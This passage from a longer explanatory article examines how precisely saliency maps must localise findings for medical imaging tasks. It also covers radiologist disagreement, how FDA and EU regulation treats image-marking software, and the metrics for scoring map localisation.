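To direct a doctor's attention, a map needs a bright point near the finding. On the chest film described earlier, Grad-CAM's brightest point can be 28 mm from a nodule even when the correct cell is brightest. A circle with that radius covers about 2,460 square millimetres, or 1.6% of the film, so a doctor who searches the whole circle still has far less to examine than a doctor without a map. But the doctor has to know how far to search, because someone who looks only at the brightest point will miss a 6 mm nodule if the map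 is more than 3 mm off. A developer could therefore make a coarse map safer by drawing the search area as a circle, without making the map more precise.

The same error is more of a nuisance on CT. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* recommends slices no thicker than 1.5 mm for examining a nodule. At that thickness, a 6 mm nodule appears on about four slices, and an error of 28 mm along the length of the body would put the mark about 19 slices away. A doctor can easily scroll through six or seven slices in each direction, so an error of about 10 mm seems tolerable.

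Checking whether a particular output is right requires more precision, because the doctor has to decide whether the classifier responded to the nodule or to something near it. If a rib crosses 10 mm from the nodule, the rule of half the distance requires a map precise to 5 mm. But a radiograph flattens the chest into two dimensions, so a rib or blood vessel often lies directly over the nodule, and no map of the radiograph can then separate them. A map of a CT scan can, because the scan shows the rib and the nodule at different depths.

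Telling diagnoses apart requires looking at parts of a finding. According to *Navigating pulmonary nodules*, spiculation (small needle-like projections from the edge of a nodule) makes cancer more than five times as likely, while a smooth edge lowers the risk about fivefold. Calcium in the centre of a nodule suggests that it is benign, but off-centre calcium raises concern. In a nodule 10 mm across, the two positions might be 3 mm apart, so a map would have to be accurate to about 1.5 mm to show which one the classifier used. Spicules are thin and may need even finer detail.

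Some lung nodules are partly solid and partly hazy, and doctors manage these by the size of the solid part. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* gives the example of a 17 mm nodule with a 5 mm solid part, which doctors manage under the guidance for solid parts smaller than 6 mm. A map that highlights all 17 mm would closely match a radiologist's outline, but it would not show whether the classifier had responded to the solid part, which determines the patient's care.

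A biopsy needs a target point inside the lesion. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* reports a trial in which sampling through the airways was about as accurate as a needle through the chest wall for nodules as small as 10 mm. To hit a 10 mm nodule, the target must be within 5 mm of its centre. Doctors guide the instrument with the scan itself, and a map would at most help them choose between nodules. If the nearest other nodule is 40 mm away, the map can be off by just under 20 mm and still point closest to the right one.

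Treatment planning requires more precision because it needs a boundary. Suppose a clinician uses a map to outline a spherical tumour 10 mm across. If the outline is 1 mm too far out all round, it contains 73% more volume than the tumour. If it is 1 mm too far in, it leaves out 49% of the tumour. Saliency maps are badly suited to this task because their brightness usually fades gradually, so the width of the highlighted area depends on the cut-off someone chooses.

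Auditing a classifier for shortcuts can be the least demanding of the tasks that need a location. A lead marker in the corner of a film may be 150 mm from the nearest nodule, so even with an error of 70 mm, the map's brightest point would still be closer to the marker than to the nodule. An auditor can also average over many images. If the errors are random and typically 20 mm, the average position over 100 films with the marker in the same corner will be off by only about 2 mm. Averaging does not reduce an error that is always in the same direction, or make a wide highlight narrower. A chest drain needs a much finer map, because the drain is only several millimetres wide.

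The table lists these tolerances, which are estimates based on the sizes of the findings and the decisions that follow from them. A specialist could reasonably argue for different ones.

| Task | What the map must show | Error it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the reading list | Nothing | Any |
| Directing attention on a chest radiograph | A point near the finding | About 30 mm if the doctor searches around the point; 3 mm for a 6 mm nodule if not |
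| Directing attention on CT | A point on or near the right slices | About 10 mm |
| Checking a single output | The finding or the structure beside it | Half the distance between them, often about 5 mm |
| Telling diagnoses apart | A part of the finding, such as its edge or its calcium | 1 to 2 mm for a lung nodule; less for breast calcifications |
| Aiming a biopsy | A point inside the lesion | 5 mm for a 10 mm nodule |
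| Planning treatment | The boundary | About 1 mm |
| Auditing for shortcuts | The region used across many images | Several centimetres for a marker in the corner; a few millimetres for a chest drain |

On a 320-pixel chest radiograph, Grad-CAM's cells measure 35 by 43 mm, which is fine enough for the tasks in the first two rows and for some audits. This comparison is based only on cell size and assumes that the map highlights the correct cell.

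### How far do radiologists agree with each other?

Reference outlines are imprecise, which limits how much precision we can demand of a map. Because manual measurements on CT vary, *Navigating pulmonary nodules* counts nodule growth as significant only if it is at least 1.5 mm. A 6 mm nodule that grows by that much nearly doubles in volume.

Intersection over union, a common score for comparing outlines, is the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. If two radiologists outline the same nodule as concentric circles 6 mm and 7.5 mm across, the score is 36/56.25, or 0.64. A saliency map that matched the first radiologist's outline perfectly would therefore score only 0.64 against the second's. For a finding 60 mm across, the same 1.5 mm difference in diameter would give a score of 0.95. A hospital that required 0.8 for every finding would set a standard that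 radiologists themselves may not meet on small nodules, while accepting errors of several millimetres on large findings.

Real disagreements can be much larger. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, trained a classifier on 1,371 MRI images of muscle and made saliency maps for five images that a senior radiologist had outlined. They asked seven other radiologists to mark the same five images, and calculated what share of each map's total brightness fell inside each person's marking. For one map, the share was 80% with the senior radiologist's outline and ranged from 0% to 84% with the other seven. A researcher who had only one of these markings could have reported that the map was excellent or useless, depending on which radiologist made it.

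The seven also differed from the senior radiologist: on average, between 48% and 97% of the area each of them marked lay inside the senior radiologist's outline. The radiologist with 97% had evidently marked the right places, but scored only 0.25 on a second measure, which takes as many top-ranked pixels as the outline contains and calculates the fraction that fall inside it. The saliency maps averaged 0.39 on this measure, higher than five of the seven radiologists. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues count this in the maps' favour, but the measure puts radiologists at a disadvantage because a map ranks every pixel in the image. A radiologist who correctly marks only a small part of the diseased muscle gives no ranking for the rest, which lowers the score.

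The study used only five images, too few to show how much radiologists typically disagree, but it suggests that they can disagree about which tissue to mark as well as where its edge lies. One remedy is to collect several outlines and check whether the map differs from them more than they differ from each other. Another is to use a score that depends less on an exact outline. In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) scored each map by the share of its brightness inside the marked area and did not penalize it for leaving part of that area dark, so they could use generous boxes. For a classifier that looked for meniscus tears on knee MRI, they drew a box around each whole meniscus (a pad of cartilage). This avoids arguments about the exact edge, but a map that highlights the intact end of the meniscus scores as well as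 one that highlights the tear.

### What do clinicians ask for?

Jin and colleagues interviewed and surveyed 30 neurosurgeons who had tried a prototype that graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and displayed a heat map. From this study, their own pilot experiments and earlier research, they drew up five guidelines for explanations in medicine:

- A clinician should understand the explanation without technical training.
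- It should be relevant to the way doctors reason about a case.
- It should be truthful about how the model reached its output, which is faithfulness under another name.
- Its plausibility should be informative, so that it looks reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when the model is wrong.
- It should be ready within the time that the doctor can wait.

None of the five is a distance or a minimum score. Jin and colleagues say there is no benchmark for how truthful a map must be, and that the required level may depend on the task and its clinical importance. They judged all sixteen methods they tested insufficient for clinical use because the methods failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility. The time limit also restricts how fine a map can be. Grad-CAM took less than a second for a brain scan, while occlusion took about 29 minutes, far too long for an emergency.

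Unlike a single radiograph, a brain MRI examination consists of several versions of the same slices, called sequences, each of which brings out different tissue properties. Radiologists usually look for anatomy in one sequence and disease in another, so the surgeons wanted the map to show which sequence mattered most to the model, as well as the place within it. Even a perfectly sharp Grad-CAM map could not have shown which sequence mattered most in this study, because the network merged the four sequences in its first layer and there was only one map for all of them.

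Clinicians' ratings of maps are an unreliable basis for a standard. The surgeons in this study agreed poorly about which maps were good. Their agreement measured 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and the usual minimum is 0.667, and 0.009 on Fleiss' kappa, which is almost no agreement beyond chance. A developer who adjusted a map to satisfy one surgeon could not expect another to approve of it.

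The radiologists in the distal myopathy study agreed more with one another. When Abbaspour Onari and colleagues surveyed them, none of the seven agreed that the maps avoided highlighting irrelevant or misleading areas. One complained of "too many areas highlighted outside the region of interest", and another had expected the red area to be more symmetrical. Five said they distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it, although it classified about 95% of the images correctly. The complaints are understandable, because the maps had a grid of only 14 by 14 cells and on average just 30% of their brightness lay inside the senior radiologist's outline. But the group was small, consisted mostly of residents and clinical researchers, and judged only five maps from one new method. A few of them called individual maps "meaningful" or "fairly useful", which suggests that a map can be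 of some help even when it is too vague to trust.

Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surveyed 47 neurosurgeons about software that outlines structures on endoscope video during pituitary surgery. The surgeons saw the same still frame with five kinds of additional information. The saliency map got the lowest average satisfaction score, 3.62, and a map of how certain the software was about each part of its outline got the highest, 4.18. One surgeon objected that the saliency map focused on obvious boundaries rather than the transitional areas between structures, "which are the most dangerous from a surgical point of view".

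That remark came from one person, and the displays were mock-ups hand-coloured by the researchers, so the survey can't show how well real saliency maps perform. The task also differed from diagnosis. A surgeon drilling near the carotid artery may injure it if the outline is a millimetre off, whereas a radiologist deciding whether a nodule is present can tolerate a blurred edge. The remark is relevant to treatment planning, where the boundary matters in much the same way, and to diagnoses that depend on the edge of a lesion, but it has little bearing on a map that only has to direct attention.

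There is little research on what clinicians need. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) examined 102 works that proposed or applied explanation methods for medical images. Of these, 35% tested the explanations only by computation, 8% tested them with physicians, and 5% did both. Later studies such as the two above add evidence, but each covers one specialty and a few images.

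### Where, but not what or why

Some critics doubt that finer maps would solve the problem. They argue that a saliency map shows where the model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was or why it counted. Khan and colleagues make this point about surgery and add that clinicians want to know how confident the model is. Jin and colleagues reach a similar view from how doctors read images. A doctor locates a feature, identifies what is wrong with it, and then reasons from such features to a diagnosis. A heat map helps only with the first step. The neurosurgeons in their study were puzzled by highlighted areas even when they would have chosen the same areas themselves.

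Suppose a classifier labels a 10 mm lung nodule malignant, and its saliency map follows the nodule's outline exactly. The classifier may have responded to the nodule's size, its density, its spiculated edge or some calcium inside it. A radiologist would take the spicules as good evidence of cancer, but calcium in the centre as evidence against it. The map would look the same in every case, so the radiologist can't tell from it whether the classifier relied on good evidence.

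A defender of saliency maps can reply that this argument is much stronger against using maps to justify a diagnosis than against using them to find abnormalities. When a map directs a radiologist to a nodule they had overlooked, the radiologist can see what it is and work out what it means. They don't need the classifier's reason, just as they wouldn't need a colleague's reason for pointing at the film.

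Location can also show what the evidence was if the possible kinds of evidence lie in different places. If a faithful map with a resolution of 1 mm highlighted only the rim of the nodule, central calcium would be an unlikely explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues reasoned this way from their retinal map, which could not have supported their inference if its cells had been larger than the lesions. Readers can therefore answer some of the critics' questions with a more precise map.

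A saliency map can't show whether a classifier relied on a nodule's size or its average density, because both are properties of the whole nodule and have no location of their own. The map might highlight the same area in either case, at any resolution. Once a map is fine enough to separate the parts of a finding, which takes a resolution of about 1 or 2 mm for a lung nodule, a finer map would tell the doctor little more about what the classifier used. To distinguish size from density, someone would have to change one while keeping the other constant and see whether the classifier's score changes.

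## What do regulators require of software that marks a place in an image?

Neither the United States nor the European Union sets a maximum distance by which a mark on a medical image may miss the abnormality, so the tolerances estimated above, such as 10 mm for directing attention on CT, are not legal requirements. Under US law, whether software may mark a place at all depends on the purpose for which the manufacturer sells it.

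The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, with radiology among the leading fields, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came to market through 510(k) notification, a procedure for moderate-risk devices in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate). A new program for marking lung nodules therefore has to match an older program rather than meet a fixed standard of precision.

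### Triage and detection software in US law

An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, defines triage software as software that notifies clinicians when an urgent image is waiting but does not mark, highlight or direct users' attention to a specific location in the original image. Detection software, by contrast, is intended to identify, mark, highlight "or in any other manner direct attention to" parts of an image that may be abnormal, according to the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers.

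In a 2026 comment to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (ACR) matches each type of radiology software to its regulation. The table adds what each type does with location.

| Type of software | Regulation | What it does | Does it mark a place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 892.2080 | Notifies clinicians of urgent images | No |
| Detection | 892.2070; 892.2050 for some CT and chest radiograph products | Directs attention to possible abnormalities | Yes |
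| Diagnosis | 892.2060 | Characterizes lesions that may be cancer | It describes a lesion, but finding it is not its purpose |
| Detection and diagnosis | 892.2090 | Finds, locates and characterizes abnormalities | Yes |

In 2021 the FDA cleared Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which is related to the Lunit program whose heat map confused one of the doctors in Singapore. It flags chest radiographs with a suspected pneumothorax or fluid around the lung so that a radiologist can read them sooner. Its intended uses don't include directing attention to a part of the image, so a US radiologist gets a flag for the whole radiograph.

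OsteoDetect, which the FDA authorized in 2018, belongs to the last type in the table. It highlights wrist fractures on radiographs. Its manufacturer, Imagen, had to submit evidence of how well the software both detects and locates fractures, and tested it on 1,000 radiographs against the judgement of three orthopaedic hand surgeons. In a second study, 24 clinicians read 200 cases and found fractures more accurately with the software than without it.

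### When does an explanation count as a mark?

Suppose a company sells triage software for pneumothorax, and its customers want to know why the software flagged a particular patient. If the company laid a Grad-CAM map over the radiograph to explain the flag, the product would no longer fit the definition of triage software, because a bright patch over the top of the left lung directs a radiologist's attention there even if the company labels it an explanation. The company would probably have to seek clearance for the product as detection software and test the map accordingly.

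The FDA's definitions depend on what the software is intended to do for the clinician, not on how it produces the highlight. The agency can infer that intention from the company's advertising and the product's design as well as from its label. A disclaimer that the map shows what the classifier used, not where the disease is, would therefore not by itself determine how the definitions apply. The disclaimer could still be accurate, because the two can differ, as they did for the classifiers that identified brain tumours from the surrounding tissue.

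A saliency map that only the company's engineers use, to audit the classifier for shortcuts, does not change the product's category because it does not direct a clinician's attention. The category is less clear if the software sends a doctor's phone a preview image with a coloured patch. The triage definition mentions the original image, and a company could argue that the preview is a different image. This argument seems weak, because the doctor will then look at the same spot in the original.

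Cleared detection software can add a heat map without changing regulatory category, but the map may highlight a different or larger area than the marks the company tested. In its 2022 guidance on 510(k) submissions for detection software, the FDA recommends a new study with clinicians when a product's marks differ substantially in location or extent from those of its predicate (the already marketed product it is compared with) and the difference raises clinical concerns.

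Adding a heat map also does not put image software outside FDA regulation. US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, which a heat map might seem to provide. Another, as Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains, is that the software is not intended to analyse a medical image. A classifier for radiographs therefore does not qualify, however good its explanations are.

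In October 2025, a manufacturer asked the FDA to exempt all four types of software in the table from 510(k) notification, which would have let companies that met certain conditions sell new marking software without first submitting their test results. The FDA refused in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the FDA's concerns as variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring products after they go on sale.

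### How does the FDA want manufacturers to test a mark?

Of the two guidance documents from 2022, the one on 510(k) submissions deals mainly with testing the software by itself, and *Clinical Performance Assessment* deals with reader studies, in which clinicians read cases with and without the software. Neither is binding, and a manufacturer may use other methods that satisfy the law. Both exclude triage software and products under 892.2090, such as OsteoDetect.

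Before testing, the manufacturer has to establish where each abnormality is. The FDA allows it to base this on a biopsy or laboratory test, a follow-up examination, the output of another device or the judgement of clinicians. A biopsy can confirm that a nodule is cancer, but someone has to mark the nodule on the image. If clinicians mark it, the FDA recommends reporting how many there were, their qualifications and instructions, what they knew about the patient, and how the manufacturer combined their answers when they disagreed. These clinicians should not also be readers in the study of the software's benefit.

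The results should reflect any disagreement among these experts. One method the FDA suggests is resampling, which means drawing many random panels from the available experts and recalculating the software's performance with each. In the distal myopathy study, one map could look excellent or useless depending on which radiologist had marked the image, and resampling would have shown this.

The manufacturer also needs a rule for when a mark counts as correct. The FDA lists five criteria in common use:

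- whether the centre of the mark lies inside the reference region;
- the distance between the two centres;
- that distance divided by the maximum width of the reference region;
- the share of the mark that overlaps the reference region;
- the intersection over union of the two.

The choice of criterion can decide whether a map passes. Suppose software marks one whole Grad-CAM cell, 35 by 43 mm, and a 6 mm nodule lies inside it with its centre 10 mm from the cell's centre. The mark is correct under a rule that allows 15 mm between the centres, but wrong under one that requires the centre of the mark to lie inside the nodule. It scores about 2% under either overlap criterion, because the nodule fills so little of the cell.

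The criteria can also give conflicting results for a mark that is too small. If the software places a 2 mm dot inside a collection of fluid 60 mm across, the whole dot overlaps the reference region, so it scores 100% on the fourth criterion but only about 0.1% on the fifth. The dot would be adequate for a doctor who only needs to notice the fluid, but useless for measuring how far the fluid extends.

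The manufacturer chooses both the criterion and the threshold. The FDA prescribes no number, but it asks the manufacturer to justify these choices scientifically, match them to the product's intended use and claims, and fix them before the test begins. This flexibility is reasonable because the tolerable error varies so much between findings and tasks. However, it also means that two products with a reported sensitivity of 90% may have passed tests of very different difficulty.

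To make lenient scoring rules easier to spot, the FDA recommends reporting performance at several distance and overlap thresholds, with plots where appropriate. Such a plot would show if a program found 90% of nodules with a tolerance of 20 mm but only 40% with a tolerance of 5 mm. The FDA also recommends putting the scoring criteria in the user manual, where a hospital can compare them with its own needs.

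The five criteria require a mark with a centre or an edge, so the manufacturer of software that produces a heat map must either reduce the map to its brightest point or choose a brightness above which an area counts as marked. A lower cut-off will capture more of the abnormality but also more healthy tissue. If the displayed mark is an outline, the FDA recommends testing its extent as well as its location.

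#### Testing the software alone

The FDA recommends standalone testing whether or not the manufacturer also runs a reader study. In this testing, the software processes images that its developers did not use in training, and the manufacturer reports the share of abnormalities it marks correctly and the average number of false marks per case. The manufacturer should include confidence intervals and break the results down by factors such as lesion size and type. Without that breakdown, an overall result could hide poor performance on small nodules, for which the position of the mark matters most.

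The manufacturer should count false marks separately for patients with and without an abnormality. Software that always displayed a heat map would in effect put a false mark on nearly every normal radiograph, because a map that is not uniform has a brightest point even when there is nothing to find. A developer can avoid this by displaying the map only when the classifier's score exceeds a threshold, but the number of false marks then depends on the classifier's errors as well as the map's.

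If possible, the manufacturer should run the new product and its predicate on the same images and compare where they put their marks. The FDA notes that two programs with similar sensitivity and similar numbers of false marks may mark different structures, and so could affect clinicians differently.

A manufacturer that updates its own software may be able to use this comparison instead of a reader study if the new version finds more abnormalities without more false marks, or makes fewer false marks without missing more abnormalities. The new marks must also be reasonably consistent with the old ones in location and extent.

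#### Testing clinicians with the software

For products under 892.2070, such as software that marks lung nodules on radiographs, the law requires the manufacturer to show that clinicians read images better when they use the software according to its instructions.

The usual design has several clinicians read the same set of cases with and without the software, so 10 readers and 200 cases produce 4,000 readings. If clinicians read the cases in separate sessions, the FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks so that they don't remember them. The FDA also lists features of the mark that can affect the result, including its size, shape, type of border and distance from the abnormality. Software that places marks imprecisely could therefore fail this test even without a rule on how many millimetres off a mark can be, because readers who search the wrong part of the lung may do no better than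 they would unaided.

However, the test may miss a badly placed mark. The FDA recommends that the main analysis include a measure based on the ROC curve, such as the AUROC, which reflects how well readers separate abnormal cases from normal ones. In its usual form, this measure does not take into account where the reader saw the abnormality. If a patient has a nodule in one lung, and a mark over a harmless shadow in the other leads a radiologist to call the film abnormal, the answer counts as correct even though the radiologist never saw the nodule.

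The FDA lists alternatives that take location into account, including two variants of the ROC curve and a direct measure of how accurately readers locate findings, but it requires none of them. A hospital that wants to know whether a product's marks are precise should therefore look for one of these measures or the standalone results, as well as the AUROC.

### What does the FDA expect of explanations?

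The documents from 2022 set the same test for a heat map as for any other mark, which is whether it helps clinicians find disease. They do not cover whether the map is faithful. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on AI in medical devices generally, comes closer to addressing faithfulness.

The draft lists heat maps among the displays that users may be able to turn on and off. For such features, the manufacturer should describe the settings, who can change them and how they could affect users' decisions. The FDA would therefore have reason to examine a heat map even if it is optional.

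In an appendix to the draft, the FDA says that explanations can make a model more transparent and give users more confidence in its output, but warns that poorly designed or unvalidated explanations "could also significantly mislead users". It asks manufacturers to validate explanations "through appropriate testing" but does not specify the test. A manufacturer might test whether clinicians understand the map, whether it agrees with radiologists' outlines, or whether covering the highlighted pixels changes the model's score, and a map can pass any one of these tests but fail the other two.

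The FDA notes in the same appendix that informing users of a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. If a saliency map often highlighted healthy tissue, for example, a caption telling doctors to interpret it with care would not help them know when to ignore it.

The FDA has not yet finalized its 2025 draft guidance. An earlier agenda put the final version on the agency's B-list, its second tier of priorities, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now a top priority for the twelve months from October 2026. The FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) states that this paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it does not replace the 2025 document.

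### What does the EU require?

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, and reaches class III, the highest, if the decision could lead to death or irreversible harm. The class does not depend on whether the software marks a place, so adding a heat map to triage software would not in itself change its class, although it could move the software to another category in the US. But if locating disease becomes part of the product's intended purpose, the manufacturer needs clinical evidence for that too.

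The Regulation requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their intended purpose and manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy. As in the US, the manufacturer proposes the accuracy figure. For software in class IIa or above, an independent organization called a notified body then assesses whether the product meets the requirements.

AI software that needs this independent assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must describe its accuracy, its known limitations and any features that help explain its output.

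Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The Act mentions "interpretation tools and methods" as something to take into account, but lets the manufacturer choose the tool.

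Neither the EU nor the US requires a saliency map. A manufacturer could try to satisfy Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act without one, by providing a clearly explained score, error rates for different kinds of patient and training for the doctors who use the software. A saliency map that looks as convincing for wrong outputs as for correct ones would encourage the over-reliance that Article 14 is meant to prevent. Neither article sets a test or minimum score for deciding whether a map is good enough.

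Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The right covers uses that the Act lists separately, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job, but not diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Where the right applies, the explanation must describe the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for the outcome, but it need not include a picture.

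The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of its assessment of the device under the Medical Device Regulation, so manufacturers do not need two separate approvals. They can keep the documents for both laws in one file.

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which include medical devices. Software already on the market by then generally comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly.

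In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act's list of regulated products. If legislators adopt this, Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply directly to diagnostic software, and the Commission would have to introduce their requirements through rules under the Medical Device Regulation.

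## How is a map's precision measured?

Researchers can compare a heat map with a reference outline by converting the map into an outline or by using its brightness values directly. The same map can score perfectly on one measure and poorly on another.

Suppose the chest film described earlier shows a round finding 40 mm across, and the map has a single bright spot centred on it. The brightness falls evenly from 1 at the centre to 0 at 40 mm away, so the spot is twice as wide as the finding.

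### Scores that need a cut-off

The researcher chooses a cut-off and counts every brighter pixel as marked. If *A* is the marked area and *R* is the area inside the reference outline, the two usual scores are the intersection over union (IoU) from the FDA's list and the Dice score:

IoU = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A* ∪ *R*|

Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *R*| / (|*A*| + |*R*|)

Here ∩ means the area they share and ∪ the area they cover together. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and both fall if the mark is too large, too small or in the wrong place. Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank two maps in the same order on a single image. Dice is higher than IoU unless both are 0 or 1. For example, an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.67.

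In the example, the same map gets a different IoU at each of three cut-offs. A cut-off of 0.5 marks a circle 40 mm across, which matches the finding perfectly and gives an IoU of 1. A cut-off of 0.25 marks a circle 60 mm across and lowers the IoU to 0.44. A cut-off of 0.75 marks a circle 20 mm across and lowers the IoU to 0.25.

Otsu's method sets the cut-off from the map alone. For each possible cut-off *t*, it splits the pixels into a dim group and a bright group and calculates

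*w*₀(*t*) *w*₁(*t*) [*μ*₁(*t*) − *μ*₀(*t*)]²

where *w*₀ and *w*₁ are the shares of pixels in the two groups and *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ are their average brightness. It keeps the cut-off with the largest result, which is the one that best separates bright pixels from dim ones. For the example map this is very close to 0.25, so Otsu's method more than halves the score of a map that could have matched the outline exactly.

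The alternative is to try many cut-offs on a separate set of outlined images and keep the best. If every finding were 40 mm across, this would give a cut-off of 0.5 and a perfect score. But if the same bright spot appeared over a 6 mm nodule, that cut-off would give an IoU of only 0.02. Tuning also requires outlines beyond those needed for the test. ChestX-ray14 has no separate set of boxes for tuning. Qiu acknowledges making every design choice for a new method on the same boxes used to score it, which tends to inflate results.

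When the reference is a box, the researcher must also turn the marked area into a box. If the marked area has several patches, a box around the largest one can differ greatly from a box around all of them. Qiu found that the cut-off and the rule for drawing the box could each change the results by more than most of the improvements reported for new methods.

A predicted box *ρ* times as large as the reference box can have an IoU of at most 1/*ρ*, even if its position is perfect. In Qiu's tests of a DenseNet-121, the median box from class activation maps was 5.92 times as large as the radiologist's, which limits its IoU to 0.17. Researchers often count a box as correct if its IoU reaches a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, at least half of these boxes were certain to fail, but at 0.1, at least half were small enough to pass. Some papers instead divide the shared area by the area of the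 predicted box alone, but smaller boxes can then raise a method's score.

### Scores that use the brightness values

The hit rate, or pointing game, is the share of cases in which the map's brightest pixel lies inside the reference outline. It needs no cut-off, but it uses only one pixel per map, so a map that highlights the whole chest still counts as a hit if its brightest pixel is inside the outline.

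The share of saliency inside the outline uses every pixel. If *S*(*p*) is the map's brightness at pixel *p*, the share is

*E* = Σ *S*(*p*) over pixels in *R* / Σ *S*(*p*) over all pixels

This score is high when a map's brightness is concentrated on any part of the finding. Jin and colleagues used it with their loosely drawn boxes.

A good map can have a low share, because the classifier may have used the surroundings, as with the brain tumour scans. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) used a similar measure, the ratio of saliency outside an object's box to saliency inside it, to study classifiers of everyday photographs. Most of the saliency for aeroplanes and sheep lay inside the box, which suggested that the classifier made little use of the surroundings.

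The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes all possible cut-offs. The researcher lowers the cut-off step by step and at each step *n* calculates two fractions: *p*ₙ, the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outline, and *r*ₙ, the share of the outline's pixels that are marked. Statisticians call the first one precision, in a different sense from the one used here, and the second one recall. The area is

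AUPRC = Σₙ (*r*ₙ − *r*ₙ₋₁) *p*ₙ

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) reaches 1 only if every pixel inside the finding's outline is brighter on the map than every pixel outside it. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) chose this score in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* because findings take up so little of the image.

The more familiar AUROC can be very misleading for small findings. Suppose that, on a saliency map for a 320 × 320 pixel radiograph, 1,024 background pixels are brighter than all 19 pixels of a 6 mm nodule, and the rest of the background is darker. The nodule outranks 99% of the background, so the AUROC is 0.99. But a reader starting from the brightest pixel would check 1,024 wrong ones before reaching the nodule, so the AUPRC is only about 0.01. *SEFCA-Net*, which describes a network for outlining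 eye damage from diabetes, omits the AUROC for this reason.

Plain accuracy, the share of pixels classified correctly, has the same weakness. *Weakly supervised learning and interpretability for endometrial whole slide image diagnosis* compares thresholded maps with experts' outlines on 129 microscope slides of cancer in the lining of the womb. The average accuracy was 0.89, but the F1 score, another name for Dice, was 0.59.

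The table shows how the example map does on each score.

| Score | Example map | What the score ignores |
|---|---|---|
| IoU at cut-offs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.44, 1 and 0.25 | How far a pixel is above or below the cut-off |
| Dice at the same cut-offs | 0.62, 1 and 0.40 | The same |
| Hit rate | Hit | Every pixel except the brightest |
| Share of saliency inside the outline | 0.50 | How the brightness is spread within the outline |
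| AUPRC | 1 | How much brighter one pixel is than another |

Developers disagree about which score is fair. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a company's report on a model that drafts radiology reports, calls IoU and Dice "the wrong yardstick" for attention maps because a model can attend to the right region without tracing the lesion's edge. The report instead counts a hit when the highlighted region falls within the reference region. The company has an interest in the more lenient score, but its argument is sound if the map only has to direct a doctor's attention. An overlap score is better for planning treatment, where an error of 1 mm matters and a hit provides almost no useful information.

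### What would an uninformative map score?

A hit rate of 30% would be impressive for small nodules but poor for a heart that fills 30% of the image, where a random point would do equally well. The chance level is the score that a map with no information would reach. For the hit rate, it is the area of the outline divided by the area of the image. A uniform map puts the same fraction of its saliency inside the outline, and the AUPRC of a random map is also close to this value.

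Jaheen corrects for chance by comparing the average brightness inside the lesion with the average brightness outside it. If *E* is the lesion's share of the saliency and *π* is its share of the area, the score is

*λ* = log₂ { (*E*/*π*) / [(1 − *E*)/(1 − *π*)] }

Precision is measured in bits. A uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size, and each additional bit means the lesion is twice as bright relative to the background.

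Suppose that a lesion covers 2% of an image and receives 20% of the saliency. Its brightness on the saliency map is 0.20/0.02 = 10 times the map's average, while the background's is 0.80/0.98 = 0.82 times the average. The ratio is 12.25, or about 3.6 bits. On another image, the heart covers 30% and receives 40% of the saliency. The heart's brightness is 1.33 times the average and the background's is 0.86 times, so the ratio is 1.56, or about 0.6 bits. The heart's map is only slightly better than a uniform map, even though the heart receives twice the lesion's share of the saliency.

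A map can score high in bits and still be hard to use. In the first image, 80% of the saliency lies outside the lesion, and the brightest pixel may also be outside it, so a doctor who saw that map might well look in the wrong place.

The formula also gives minus infinity if the lesion gets no saliency. Jaheen prevents this by mixing in 1% of a uniform map, which changes the two results above by less than 0.02 bits but sets a minimum score of about −6.7 bits. The mixing also caps the score at about 12.3 bits for a lesion covering 2% of the area and 8.4 bits for one covering 30%. Small lesions can therefore still score higher than large ones, and Jaheen adjusts for lesion size when comparing groups of patients.

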